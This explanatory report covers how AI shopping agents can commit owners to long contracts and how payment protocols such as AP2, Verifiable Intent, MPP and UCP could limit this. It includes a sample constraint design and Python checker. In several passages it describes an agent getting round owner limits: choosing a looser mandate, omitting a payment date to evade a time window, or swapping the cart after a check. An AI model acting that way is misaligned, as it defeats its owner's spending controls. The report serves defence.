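A dispute is unlikely to recover the $192 for offer B if the merchant charged the advertised price and provides the service. Disputing instalments is also a poor way to leave offer C. The issuer might reverse a $16 instalment because the company had stopped the payments, but the company would then owe the mailing service that $16 again. A card dispute decides who bears the charge under the network's rules, but the merchant can still pursue the debt outside the card system.

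### Cancel first, then close the card

An owner who finds an unwanted commitment should first stop the agent from buying anything else, but leave the card open if possible. Many refunds go back to the original card. In the UK, traders must use the original payment method for statutory refunds unless the consumer agrees otherwise. The merchant may also need the card to collect an exit fee. Closing the card first can delay a quick cancellation while the owner arranges another way to pay the fee or receive the refund.

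The order is:

1. Remove the agent's access to the card and to the supplier's account, and make sure that a person can still log in.
2. Cancel with the merchant in writing. Ask for the end date, the amount still due and any refund, and request deletion of the stored card details.
3. Pay what the contract requires, including any exit fee, and wait for confirmation and any refund.
4. Close the card without a replacement. If other suppliers use it, ask the issuer to stop payments to this merchant instead.
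5. Check the statement after the next billing date, and dispute any charge the contract no longer permits.

If a large charge is due within hours or the merchant does not respond, the owner should stop the payment at once and send the cancellation the same day. With offer E, for example, stopping the payment during the trial could keep the $192 in the owner's account, but only the cancellation prevents the annual plan from starting.

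## Writing the limit into signed agent mandates

The issuer applies a card's limits without knowing what the agent bought, but a signed mandate can also go to the merchant, which does know. In principle, an owner could sign "nothing longer than 31 days" and have the merchant's software refuse a longer plan. AP2, the open specification for agent purchases, has most of the features this would need, but version 0.2 has time limits only for the payment, not for the length of the contract.

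### How AP2 works when the owner is away

In AP2, the owner sets constraints in advance by signing "open" mandates. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase. Older articles about AP2 describe intent and cart mandates, which belong to version 0.1.

AP2 divides the work among five roles, and one company can fill several of them:

- The **shopping agent** finds the product and puts the order together.
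- The **trusted surface** is a screen, such as a page in a wallet app, that shows the owner the mandates and collects their approval. It must run on ordinary software without a language model.
- The **credential provider** supplies the card details or token for the payment.
- The **merchant** provides the order and its price.
- The **merchant's payment processor** collects the money.

Suppose the company wants its agent to find a newsletter plan while the staff are away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps:

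1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which restricts what it may buy, and an open payment mandate, which restricts how it may pay.
2. The owner reads both on the trusted surface and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The owner leaves. The agent chooses a plan, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout object, the structured record of the order.
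4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that order.
5. The credential provider checks the open and closed payment mandates, sometimes together with the card network, and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the order against the owner's constraints and starts the payment.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

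Because the agent drafts the constraints, the owner has to read them carefully in step 2. If the agent leaves out the list of approved merchants, the owner signs a mandate that works at any merchant. The agent also selects which open mandate to use for an order, and AP2 does not specify how. If a strict and a loose mandate are both open, the agent may use the loose one.

The merchant or the credential provider can also interrupt the purchase by returning an `unresolved_constraint` error, which brings the owner back to approve the finished order. A cautious credential provider could do this for every seller of subscriptions, but it would help only if the order shown to the owner included the contract's length.

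### The time limits on a payment

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints. Three restrict the payee, the payment instrument and the firm that initiates a bank payment. A fourth sets a range for the amount, and a fifth ties the payment mandate to one open checkout mandate, so the agent cannot pair it with a more permissive one. The other three concern timing or repeated payments. The mandate can also have its own expiry time.

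| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_recurrence` | How often the agent may reuse the mandate and, optionally, how many times | How long each purchase lasts |
| `execution_date` | The earliest and latest dates for the payment | When the service ends |
| `budget` | The total the agent may spend by reusing the mandate | How many months or years the money buys |
| `exp` | When the mandate stops working | Contracts the agent entered before then |

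The recurrence constraint is the easiest to misread. Its `frequency` can be on demand, daily, weekly, every two weeks, monthly, quarterly or annually, but the checker only tests whether enough time has passed since the last payment under the same mandate. An owner might choose "monthly" believing that it restricts the agent to monthly plans. The first payment passes the test no matter what the agent is buying, because there is no earlier payment to compare it with.

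AP2's examples include a monthly frequency with at most 12 occurrences and, separately, a budget of $1,000. If an owner combined the two, the agent could buy offer B, the $192 annual plan, once a month for five months, spending $960 before a sixth purchase would exceed the budget.

The constraint works better for a service that the agent buys one month at a time. If offer A's renewal is off, an owner could allow three monthly payments of exactly $20 to the mailing service. The agent can then spend at most $60, and the company can leave after any month. The exact amount rules out the annual plan, and the frequency spaces out the payments. If renewal is on, the three-payment limit may not prevent a fourth charge, because it covers only payments for which the agent presents the mandate, and a merchant can charge a stored card without the agent.

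A mandate without a recurrence constraint is for a single purchase. AP2 makes the agent responsible for following this rule. The agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But AP2 also warns that the agent is a potential attacker, so an owner should ask whether the credential provider itself refuses a second use.

The limit also depends on how the checking software handles a missing execution date. AP2 treats a payment mandate without one as an order to pay immediately. FARIGATE, a product that verifies agents' payments against AP2 mandates, fills in the date of its decision and checks that date against the owner's window. According to FARIGATE, this is deliberately stricter than AP2's reference software. If software skips the check instead, an agent can avoid the window by leaving out the date, and only the mandate's expiry limits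 when it can pay.

Programs could also misread the amounts in a mandate. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, and its full sample mandate follows this, with $200 written as 20000. But the short example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. AP2 defines the budget without a unit, and the example is 1000.00. If one program reads a figure as cents and another reads it as dollars, their limits will differ by a factor of 100.

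### An annual plan under a 30-day mandate

On 1 March, the company signs two mandates that let its agent pay the mailing service up to $200. Both expire at the end of 30 March. The owner wants a newsletter for one event and hasn't looked at the price list, so the checkout mandate names the merchant but no particular plan. On 20 March, the agent selects offer B.

| Check | Who makes it | Owner's limit | The purchase | Result |
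|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Credential provider and network | Up to $200 | $192 | Passes |
| Payee | Credential provider and network | Mailing service | Mailing service | Passes |
| Payment date | Credential provider and network | 1 to 30 March | 20 March | Passes |
| Expiry | Everyone who verifies a mandate | 30 March | 20 March | Passes |
| Seller | Merchant | Mailing service | Mailing service | Passes |

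Everyone applied the owner's limits correctly, but the company has still paid for a year of service it can't return. The 30-day limit restricted when the agent could pay, and it paid on day 20. Offer C, which has a one-year minimum term and a first payment of $16, would pass the same checks.

In AP2's sample, the owner allows up to $200 at one merchant, and the agent spends $199 on a pair of gold trainers. If the agent instead bought a year of web hosting from that merchant at the same price, the payment mandate would have the same amount and payee.

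### What the payment side receives

The closed payment mandate must contain the payee, the amount, the payment instrument and a `transaction_id`, which is the hash of the merchant's signed checkout object. The credential provider can tell from this hash that the agent has settled on one order at this price, but not whether the order covers a month or a year.

The bank can't identify the plan by guessing either. If the mailing service's signature were always the same for the same order, someone could collect signed orders for each plan, hash them and look for a match. AP2 prevents this by requiring signatures that vary. This protects buyers' privacy but also stops a well-meaning bank from recognising an annual plan.

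AP2 defines separate roles, but one company may fill more than one of them. The credential provider may also be the firm that runs the agent, or the merchant. Such a firm might already have the checkout object and could examine it before releasing a token. An owner who relies on this check needs to know that the firm runs it in ordinary software, outside the agent's control.

### What the merchant can check

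The merchant has the order, but AP2 defines only two constraints that the merchant can apply to it. One lists allowed merchants. The other, `checkout.line_items`, lists acceptable products by identifier and title and sets the quantity of each. The order must match these line items exactly, so the agent can't add a product or leave one out.

This second constraint could have stopped the purchase of offer B. If the company's mandate had listed only offer A's identifier, the mailing service would have had to reject an order placed under B's identifier. The owner has to look up the identifiers first, and the method works only where each plan has its own. Some sellers may use a single identifier for "newsletter plan" and treat the billing period as an option, in which case both plans would match the mandate.

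A limit on quantity can help in a similar way. If a registrar records offer D, the ten-year domain registration, as ten units of a one-year product, a mandate for a quantity of one would block it. The same mandate would allow it if the registrar records it as one product with a ten-year option.

The merchant also has a conflict of interest, because it could lose a sale by enforcing the limit. An honest merchant's software will refuse a plan that exceeds the limit, but a careless or dishonest merchant can complete the order anyway. The credential provider will not notice because it sees only the hash.

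AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout object to the shopping protocol that the agent and merchant use. The sample for the trainers includes a product, a price, a shipping policy and "30-day returns", but no service dates or minimum term. Developers can add a constraint to AP2 by defining its name, data format and method of evaluation, but a constraint on contract length could not be evaluated until merchants included that length in the checkout object.

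### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft specification for proving that an agent acted within its owner's instructions. Mastercard developed it with Google and aligned it with AP2. It arranges signatures in layers, and each layer authorises the key that signs the next.

| Layer | Who signs | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The owner's identity, part of the card number and the key of the owner's device | About a year |
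| 2, owner present | Owner's device | The final order and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, owner absent | Owner's device | The owner's constraints and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, owner absent | Agent | The final payment for the network and the final order for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Like the expiry time of an AP2 mandate, these lifetimes limit how long someone can use each signature and do not affect the length of the contract.

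The third layer also splits the information much as AP2 does. The network receives the payment values and an identifier that must equal the hash of the merchant's checkout, while the merchant receives the order itself.

Mastercard has software verify the amount, payee and merchant when the agent buys, but treats product name, brand, colour and size as descriptions that only provide context. If an owner asked for a "monthly newsletter plan", the word "monthly" would most naturally be part of the description, so an annual plan at an acceptable price could still pass. The draft also lets owners restrict the items on an order, but to make "monthly" binding, the owner would again have to name the exact product.

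Under the draft, when an agent buys without its owner present, the merchant can see enough to judge whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*. A mailing service could ask before selling a year's service to an agent whose owner had requested a month, but the merchant decides whether to ask.

### Shared records of what the owner allowed

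Valid signatures on individual payments also don't show whether the payments together exceed a limit. Suppose the company allows $60 a month for software, and the agent makes three payments of $25 to different suppliers through two credential providers. Each payment is under the limit and has a valid signature, but the total is $75. Neither provider can detect this if it knows only about its own payments.

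EMVCo (2026) proposes "Intent Services" in a draft framework released for comment on 1 September. Participants in a payment could use this shared layer to register what a consumer has authorised, look it up and update it before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo has concentrated on recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a transaction. It presents the services as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent, because several companies may need the same current information.

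PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the need with a monthly spending limit. A first purchase of $70 complies, and the next two may as well, but a fourth can exceed the limit even though the credential is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

The arrangement could suit owners who want to avoid long contracts. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to keep ordering dog food for up to $80 a month. The agent decides when to order, so the customer doesn't need a subscription with the shop. Each order is a separate purchase, and the customer can end the orders by stopping the agent.

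In another of its examples, a riskier one, the customer tells the agent to renew software subscriptions unless the price rises by more than 10%. If an annual plan went from $192 to $200, a rise of about 4%, the agent would commit the customer for another year. A shared record of the old price would make the 10% rule enforceable, but the rule would still not limit the term.

The draft covers the roles in such a system and the data fields for registering an intent and tracking its status. It is a basis for possible specifications. The comment period closed on 30 September. EMVCo expects the work to suggest improvements to its existing standards, including 3-D Secure, whose fields for recurring payments already come closest to recording a contract's term.

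On 13 October, American Express, which is working with EMVCo on agent payments, published its own framework, Intent Intelligence. The customer approves instructions such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the system turns them into a token that the agent exchanges for a payment credential. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the issuer receives the approved instructions before the agent buys anything, and they set the scope of the credential.

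This timing would suit a limit on contract length, because the issuer would know the owner's wishes when it decides whether to approve the charge. But the issuer would also need to know how long the plan in the order lasts.

### Limits that need a running total

A checker can test an amount or a payee by looking at a single payment. To test a budget or a recurrence limit, it also needs a record of earlier payments, which only some implementations keep.

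FARIGATE checks signatures, merchants, payees, amount ranges and dates when an agent tries to pay. It records `budget` and `agent_recurrence` but does not enforce them, because they depend on earlier payments. If an owner signed a mandate with a $60 budget, FARIGATE would not refuse a payment that took total spending over $60. Enforcement is on its roadmap. FARIGATE shows that software can implement AP2 and accept a valid mandate without applying every limit in it, but it is one small product, and larger credential providers may handle these limits differently.

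Dakota, a payments platform, enforces running totals in its own form of mandate. When a scheduled payment is due, Dakota checks every cap and refuses the payment if it would exceed any of them. The total includes fees, so a payment of 100 USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar) with a 10 USDC fee counts as 110. Dakota also distinguishes between one budget shared by all payees and a separate cap for each. An owner who confuses the two could set a $60 limit intended as a total and let the agent spend $60 at each of three suppliers, or $180 in all.

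Even a total that works correctly can mislead an agent that plans ahead. Dakota's software can report how much of a budget remains, but Dakota warns that this doesn't reserve the money. Another payment may use it between the agent's check and its purchase, so only the test at the time of payment can determine whether the purchase fits the budget.

Reap doesn't yet support recurring purchases, according to its list of common questions, and the behaviour in each cycle is still in testing. Its *Recurring purchases* describes a standing mandate in which the user approves a maximum per charge, a merchant, a frequency and a validity period with one tap. As Reap describes it, the approval doesn't include the length of the commitment the merchant sells.

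The specifications behind these services are also at an early stage. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups are still developing it. AP2's developers provide sample code for card purchases made while the owner is absent, but the code doesn't show which merchants accept mandates. The Verifiable Intent draft was at version 0.1 in April 2026. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that American Express told a trade publication its framework had no live integrations.

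An owner should therefore ask a provider which constraints it enforces, and whether it refuses a mandate that contains one it can't enforce. Accepting the mandate and ignoring the constraint is worse than refusing, because the owner then believes the limit is in place.

### What a signed record adds in a dispute

Even if a signed mandate doesn't block a purchase, it can still be used to establish what happened. "If something goes wrong, everyone needs facts, not guesswork," said Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

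With AP2, an investigator verifies the signatures, recomputes the hash of the checkout object and compares it with the payment mandate, and checks that the receipts match their mandates. If these checks pass, the investigator knows what the owner allowed, what the merchant offered and what the agent accepted. No one can later substitute a different order, because its hash would not match.

Whether this helps the owner depends on what the signed documents contain:

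| Situation | Effect on the owner's case |
|---|---|
| The mandate allowed any plan up to $200, and the agent bought B | Weaker: the purchase was within the owner's limits |
| The mandate allowed only plan A, and the merchant sold B | Stronger: the merchant should have rejected the order |
| The signed order described a monthly plan, and the merchant later claims a year | Stronger: the merchant's own signature contradicts the claim |
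| Neither the mandate nor the order mentioned the term | Little effect: the parties have to rely on the merchant's terms |

In the first case, the company may be worse off than with an ordinary card, because the merchant can produce a signed mandate for this kind of purchase. An owner who uses mandates therefore has good reason to make them narrow, even if no software enforces the narrowest constraints.

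A clear record also matters for the protection that American Express plans to offer. It intends to cover eligible customers for charges caused by an agent's mistake, if the agent is registered and has sent the customer's authenticated instructions. Customers must first try to return the purchase where possible. According to terms quoted by ABC Money, claims may not be available when the instructions are subjective, such as those that use the word "best". An instruction to buy "the best newsletter plan" would therefore be a poor basis for a claim, whereas an investigator can verify whether a purchase met the limit "no commitment beyond 31 days" if the agent's software records that limit and the merchant's terms are available for comparison.

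Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent sets rules for who pays in a dispute. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent draft leaves dispute resolution out of scope, and AP2 provides evidence that payment networks can use to write their own rules. AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the documents or how an investigator obtains them. Its developers suggest that the hash in the payment mandate could one day be the key for requesting the order automatically.

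Until then, the owner's bank may have the payment mandate without the order it refers to. AP2 names only the agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate. If the company has shut down the agent and deleted its files, the merchant may have the only copy. The owner should have separate software save the checkout mandate, the signed order and both receipts at the time of purchase, somewhere the agent can't change them.

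## Getting merchants to state the term in machine-readable form

A signed order can show how long a contract lasts only if the merchant has included that information. Merchants usually give it to human buyers in a price list or in their terms and conditions. A checker needs it before payment, as data that has the same meaning at every merchant. One payment protocol already requires merchants to state part of this information, the billing period.

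### The billing period in the Machine Payments Protocol

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) lets a program pay for a web service as part of an ordinary web request. If an agent requests something it hasn't paid for, the seller's server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and the payment terms. To accept them, the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation. MPP's *Subscription* describes the version for recurring access, in which the server can collect a fixed amount once per billing period.

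The subscription request has three fields for time. `periodUnit` is a day, a week or a month, and `periodCount` is the number of those units in one billing period. Both are required. The optional `subscriptionExpires` is the date when permission to charge ends. There is no unit for a year, so the mailing service would give the billing period as one month for offer A, the monthly plan, and twelve months for offer B, the prepaid annual plan.

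This function, written in Python, refuses any billing period that could last more than 31 days:

```python
LONGEST = {"day": 1, "week": 7, "month": 31}

def period_allowed(request, limit=31):
    unit = request.get("periodUnit")
    count = str(request.get("periodCount"))
    if unit not in LONGEST or not count.isdecimal() or int(count) < 1:
        return False
    return int(count) * LONGEST[unit] <= limit
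```

The function multiplies the number of months by 31, so it allows a one-month request (31 days) and refuses a twelve-month one (372 days). It also refuses if either field is missing or makes no sense. Counting every month as 31 days is safe for a short limit, but under a 366-day limit it would wrongly refuse a year, so a checker with a longer limit should use calendar dates. MPP sends the count as text, and the function converts it to a number because a program that compared the text directly might rank "12" below "2".

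MPP supports these subscriptions on Tempo, a blockchain for payments in digital currencies tied to the dollar. According to MPP, the payer's signature there covers the amount, the billing period and the expiry date, so a seller can't use approval for a monthly plan to bill for a year. The payer pays for each period in advance. When the period ends, the server must collect the next charge or refuse access, so a subscription whose permission has expired lapses. An owner who doesn't allow renewals can require an expiry date that falls before the second charge.

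An MPP subscription takes its first payment at the start, so the mailing service couldn't include offer E's 14-day free trial in it. The service would have to give the free days separately and then send a new request for twelve months, which the function would reject.

But offer C, which has a one-year minimum term, passes because its billing period is one month. The request has no field for a minimum term, notice period, exit fee or refund. A seller could mention these only as free text in the optional description. The ten-year domain registration (D) and the usage credit (F) would be one-time charges, which have no billing period to check.

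Few owners can use even this check yet. MPP's *Intents* lists subscriptions for Tempo but only one-time charges for Stripe. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026), which describes the underlying web mechanism, is an individual draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, has not adopted the draft.

### Subscriptions in two checkout protocols

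Protocols for ordinary online shopping cover many more merchants, but public descriptions of one of them, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, disagree about subscriptions. The project's home page, *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, lists subscriptions among the purchases the protocol supports. In *Agentic Commerce Protocol in App built with Apps SDK*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, duncansmothers asked whether an app could sell monthly and yearly subscriptions through the protocol. Another developer replied that it was built for commerce, not app subscriptions. Both descriptions can be right if a merchant can sell a subscription as an ordinary product without stating its terms in separate fields.

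In OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the merchant returns a checkout session with items, prices, delivery options, totals, messages and links. The session has no field of its own for a contract's length or renewal. In the sample orders, each line has an item identifier, a quantity and amounts of money. A merchant could state a minimum term in a message to the customer, but software would have to interpret the wording.

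The sample requests in OpenAI's specification use a version dated 12 September 2025, while Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* dates the latest version 17 April 2026. An owner should therefore look for subscription fields in the version the merchant uses before concluding that the term is missing.

It is also uncertain how much assistants use the protocol. Adyen documents a live connection that lets merchants accept orders from assistants, but this doesn't mean any assistant is sending them. The project still invites merchants on its home page to apply to sell through ChatGPT, but Mastercard's guide describes a move towards retailers' own apps.

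The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard whose developers include Google, Shopify and Walmart. Its *Schema Reference* lists no data fields for a subscription, a renewal or a minimum term, though a merchant could express some of this information in fields meant for other purposes.

For example, UCP lets merchants price an item by a unit such as a pound or an hour. A mailing service that sold its plan by the month could enter a quantity of 1 for A and 12 for B, and a checker could multiply the quantity by the unit to get the term. But a merchant can also enter "annual plan" as a single item, which leaves the checker without a unit to multiply.

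Payment schedules could reveal offer C. UCP's *Payment Terms Extension* lets a merchant offer several ways to pay, such as one night's hotel charge now and the balance at check-in. The amounts in the chosen schedule must add up to the checkout total. If the mailing service entered C as a $192 purchase with twelve payments of $16, a checker could see that the last payment was due in eleven months. But the service could also enter $16 as the total and mention the other payments only in its terms and conditions. Even in a full schedule, the machine-readable due date is optional, and only a description in words is required.

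The next table shows which of the eight facts a checker could get from each protocol.

| Fact | MPP subscription request | UCP checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes, when the subscription is activated | Only if the merchant uses the delivery dates for it |
| Service end | Yes, for each paid period | Only if the merchant sells by units of time |
| Minimum term | No | No, though a payment schedule may reveal it |
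| Billing interval | Yes | Only through a payment schedule |
| Renewal | Partly: charges can repeat until any expiry date | No |
| Notice | No | No |
| Exit fee | No | Only as text |
| Refundability | No | Only as text, in a return policy |

Subscriptions don't appear to be a priority for UCP's developers. UCP's roadmap lists loyalty schemes, restaurants and hotels, and its *Announcements* (2026) reports a first draft for hotel bookings in September. The protocol's reach is also limited. According to Google, only selected merchants can use UCP checkout on Google's services, and only for products in the United States, Canada and Australia.

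### An illustrative constraint on commitment length

Any company can publish a UCP extension under its own domain name without approval from the protocol's developers, so merchants don't have to wait for them. Shopify expects merchants to do this for delivery arrangements that the standard fields can't describe. An extension for stating contract length could supply the data that an AP2 constraint on that length would need.

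Such a constraint has a unique type, a schema (the list of fields and their formats) and an evaluation algorithm. The design below is an illustration, and no merchant or protocol uses it.

The type is `com.example.checkout.max_commitment.1`. The domain name at the front prevents clashes with other developers' constraints, and the number at the end identifies the version.

The schema has two parts. In the open checkout mandate, the owner signs the limits, with amounts in cents:

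```json
{
  "type": "com.example.checkout.max_commitment.1",
  "max_days": 31,
  "max_exit_cost": 2000,
  "allow_renewal": true,
  "max_credit": 5000,
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

AP2 also calls for specifying which fields an agent may withhold from a recipient, and here it may withhold none. If the agent could hide the exit-cost limit, the merchant could approve a monthly plan that charges $100 to close the account.

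In the checkout object, the merchant adds a commitment record to each item, with a currency and these fields:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `kind` | `credit` for usage credit, `other` for everything else |
| `days_if_cancelled` | Commitment length if the buyer gives notice right after paying |
| `exit_cost` | What leaving at once costs beyond what the buyer has already paid |
| `days_if_nobody_acts` | Length if no one ever cancels, or `unlimited` |
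| `longest_period` | The longest period in days that the buyer pays for or must stay for, including after a trial or renewal |
| `credit_after` | The buyer's non-refundable balance after this purchase |
| `auto_reload` | Whether the merchant will top up the balance automatically |

The last two fields apply to credit, and the four before them apply to everything else. The merchant calculates the lengths because it knows its notice rules, its billing dates and the buyer's existing credit balance.

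The evaluation algorithm then works as follows:

1. Refuse the order if any item has no commitment record, if a field that applies to it is missing or invalid, or if its currency differs from the owner's.
2. For credit, refuse if `credit_after` is more than `max_credit` or if `auto_reload` is true.
3. For other items, refuse if `days_if_cancelled` is more than `max_days`.
4. Refuse if the exit costs of all items add up to more than `max_exit_cost`.
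5. Refuse if `days_if_nobody_acts` is more than `max_days`, unless `allow_renewal` is true and `longest_period` is no more than `max_days`.
6. Otherwise, allow the order.

Under step 1, missing data leads to a refusal, so a merchant with no exit fee has to enter zero instead of leaving the field blank. The same rule applies if the whole record is missing. A UCP extension takes effect only when both the agent's software and the merchant declare support for it, so an agent could omit the record by not declaring the extension, but that would also lead to a refusal.

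### The six offers under the constraint

Suppose the agent considers each offer on 1 January 2027, and the merchants fill in the records correctly. The owner allows short renewals, as in the sample mandate.

| Offer | `days_if_cancelled` | `exit_cost` | `days_if_nobody_acts` | `longest_period` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monthly plan | 31 | $0 | Unlimited | 31 | Allowed |
| B: prepaid year | 365 | $0 | Unlimited | 365 | Refused at step 3 |
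| C: one-year minimum, paid monthly | 31 | $88 | Unlimited | 365 | Refused at step 4 |
| D: ten-year domain | 3,653 | $0 | 3,653 | 3,653 | Refused at step 3 |
| E: trial, then B | 0 | $0 | Unlimited | 365 | Refused at step 5 |
| F: $200 credit | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used | Refused at step 2: balance of $200 |

Unlike the card settings, the constraint refuses C and stops E before the trial begins. The results don't depend on high prices. If every price were a tenth as high, B, D and E would still fail because of their length. C would fail at step 5 instead of step 4, since an $8.80 exit fee is within the limit. F would pass, which is reasonable for a $20 balance.

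If the mailing service left out A's exit cost, the algorithm would refuse a plan that the owner wants. Such refusals would be constant at first, because no merchant yet sends the record. Even a shop that sells trainers would have to declare zeros for its sales to pass. An owner could sign a separate mandate without the constraint for a few shops that sell only goods, and approve purchases from other merchants individually. Domain names also need their own mandate, with a `max_days` of 366.

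### Checking the order at its source

Whoever applies the limit should read the merchant's record, not the agent's summary of it. An agent that mistakes offer C for a monthly plan will probably repeat the mistake in its summary, so a checker that relies on the summary misses the errors the owner needs it to catch.

*Agentic checkout*, the documentation for a wallet that pays on behalf of agents, describes a better arrangement for merchants that use the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The agent gives the wallet its checkout session number and spending limit. The wallet fetches the session directly from the merchant and discards the agent's version of the cart. It then checks the product categories, the price of each item, the merchant's domain and the total. It doesn't check a term, but it could fetch and check a commitment record in the same way.

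The wallet must also verify that it is contacting the right merchant. If the agent supplies the web address, a fraudulent page could direct the wallet to a server that reports a 31-day term for every purchase. The checker should compare the merchant's domain with the owner's list or with the company that will receive the payment.

A signature helps show who wrote the record. With UCP's AP2 extension, the merchant signs the whole checkout response except the AP2 data, so the signature would also cover a commitment record. The checker can get the public key from the merchant's UCP profile, at a standard address on the merchant's own website. If the agent changed the term from 365 days to 31, the signature would no longer match.

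The order can also change after the check, for example if an agent shows the wallet a session containing A and then replaces A with C before paying. Under AP2, the checker can prevent this by hashing the signed order it examined and releasing the payment only if the payment mandate contains the same hash. The signed order can then come either directly from the merchant or through the agent. If the order isn't signed, the checker should fetch the session again immediately before paying, and the agent should not be able to change it between the fetch and the payment.

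### Why a merchant might declare its terms

The main attraction for merchants is the chance to sell to customers who use agents. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's home page already presents this as the reason to join. If many agents refused to buy without a commitment record, merchants would need one to reach those customers.

Merchants that sell only short plans would benefit soonest from stating the term in machine-readable form. Adding it takes some work, but they have no long contracts that it could discourage customers from buying. For merchants that also sell annual plans, whether it helps depends on how many agents check the term and how long customers stay.

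In an invented example, 100 agents would all buy offer B by mistake if the mailing service didn't declare the offer's length. Without a declaration, the service earns $192 from each agent that has no checker and nothing from the others. If it declares the length, and all 100 agents buy A instead and keep it for three months, the service earns $6,000. It then earns more by declaring only if at least 69 of the agents have a checker. If customers keep A for ten months, the service earns $20,000 by declaring, more than the $19,200 it could get from selling B to everyone.

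This leaves out refunds, disputes and the cost of the work, but it suggests that a few careful owners won't persuade merchants whose customers tend to leave early. Those merchants can also turn away strict agents, because the Agentic Commerce Protocol lets a business accept or decline purchases agent by agent.

The companies that run assistants and marketplaces have more influence. UCP already requires every checkout to include links to documents such as the privacy policy and terms of service. Its developers could also require a commitment record for subscriptions, and an assistant could leave out sellers that don't provide one. Merchants could then no longer gain an advantage over competitors by not stating the term.

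A declaration can also reduce disputes. If the mailing service has signed a record stating that B lasts 365 days and the agent accepted it, the owner can hardly claim that the service hid the length. But the service has to keep the record correct whenever it changes a price, a notice period or a trial, and an error in a signed record could leave it worse off than if it had declared nothing.

### Who answers for a wrong declaration

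Suppose the mailing service lists offer C as having no exit cost and a longest period of 31 days. The order passes, and the company learns about the one-year minimum only when it tries to leave. The company can argue that the service must honour its signed record. The service may reply that its website's terms take priority over any summary.

The extension could require merchants to accept that if the commitment record and the terms differ, the version with the shorter commitment and the lower exit cost applies. A technical document can't ensure that a court would enforce this rule, so assistant providers or card networks should also write it into their contracts with merchants. UCP orders already keep a copy of the return policies that applied at checkout. They should keep the commitment record too, because the merchant may later change its website.

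In both checkout protocols, the merchant normally remains the "merchant of record", the business that makes the sale and is financially liable for it. So a buyer would usually go to the merchant first, even if another company's software caused the error.

| Error | Who would probably have to answer for it |
|---|---|
| The merchant enters the wrong term | The merchant |
| The merchant's shop software sends the wrong value | The merchant, which may have a claim against its supplier |
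| The merchant's processor applies the constraint wrongly on its behalf | The merchant, which may have a claim against the processor |
| The owner's checker misreads a correct record | The owner, who may have a claim against the checker's supplier |

Overstating the term does less harm than understating it. If the service declares 365 days for offer A, the checker refuses an acceptable plan and the service loses a sale.

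### Asking merchants to refuse their own sales

Because AP2 leaves this constraint to the merchant, the company would depend on the mailing service to turn down its own $192 sale, which not every merchant will do. A merchant may also use the mandate to set its exit fee, since it has a reason to charge $20 if it can see that the buyer accepts exit costs of up to $20.

Both problems shrink if the merchant only states the facts and the owner's software makes the decision. The mailing service signs a record with a term of 365 days. The owner's checker runs the algorithm on it and withholds the payment. The service doesn't have to enforce anything or know the owner's limits. The checker has to control the payment and see the whole order, which an AP2 credential provider normally can't see.

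The owner still depends on the merchant to state the term truthfully, but a false record is riskier for a merchant than failing to apply a customer's limit. The record carries the merchant's signature, every affected customer can keep a copy, and anyone can compare it with the published terms. That should deter an established company but won't deter a seller that expects to disappear before anyone complains, so an owner shouldn't accept an unknown merchant's declaration for a large purchase without other checks.

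Sending the merchant a limit can still be worthwhile. An honest merchant's software may catch a mistake before the owner's checker does, and proof that the merchant received the limit helps the owner in a dispute. An owner who doesn't want to reveal the exact figures can sign a looser limit for the merchant, such as 60 days, and keep the 31-day limit in the checker.

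## Using allowlists and account restrictions when the term is unknown

Most merchants don't yet state a contract's length in a form that software can check. An owner can still read the terms of a few offers in advance, put the acceptable ones on an allowlist and have software refuse everything else. Matching a purchase to the list is much easier for software than working out the length of an unfamiliar contract. The list can contain merchants, particular plans, or items that a separate service buys on the agent's behalf.

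### Lists of merchants

A merchant list is the easiest to run, because every authorisation request identifies the merchant. It stops the agent from buying from sellers the owner has never reviewed, including fraudulent ones. But it can't block an approved seller's annual plan while allowing its monthly one. If the company approves the mailing service, the domain registrar and the seller of usage credit, all six invented offers pass, including the ten-year domain registration.

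A separate spending limit for each merchant, as on the merchant-locked cards described earlier, blocks the expensive prepayments but still allows C. A merchant allowlist may be enough for a shop that sells only goods, but if the seller also offers contracts like C, the owner needs to approve the specific plan.

### Lists of products and plans

An allowlist that contains only plan A blocks the other five offers, whatever they cost. It is hard to find software that can identify the plan the agent has chosen. The card issuer can't see the plan, but an online marketplace usually can, because it runs the checkout for its sellers.

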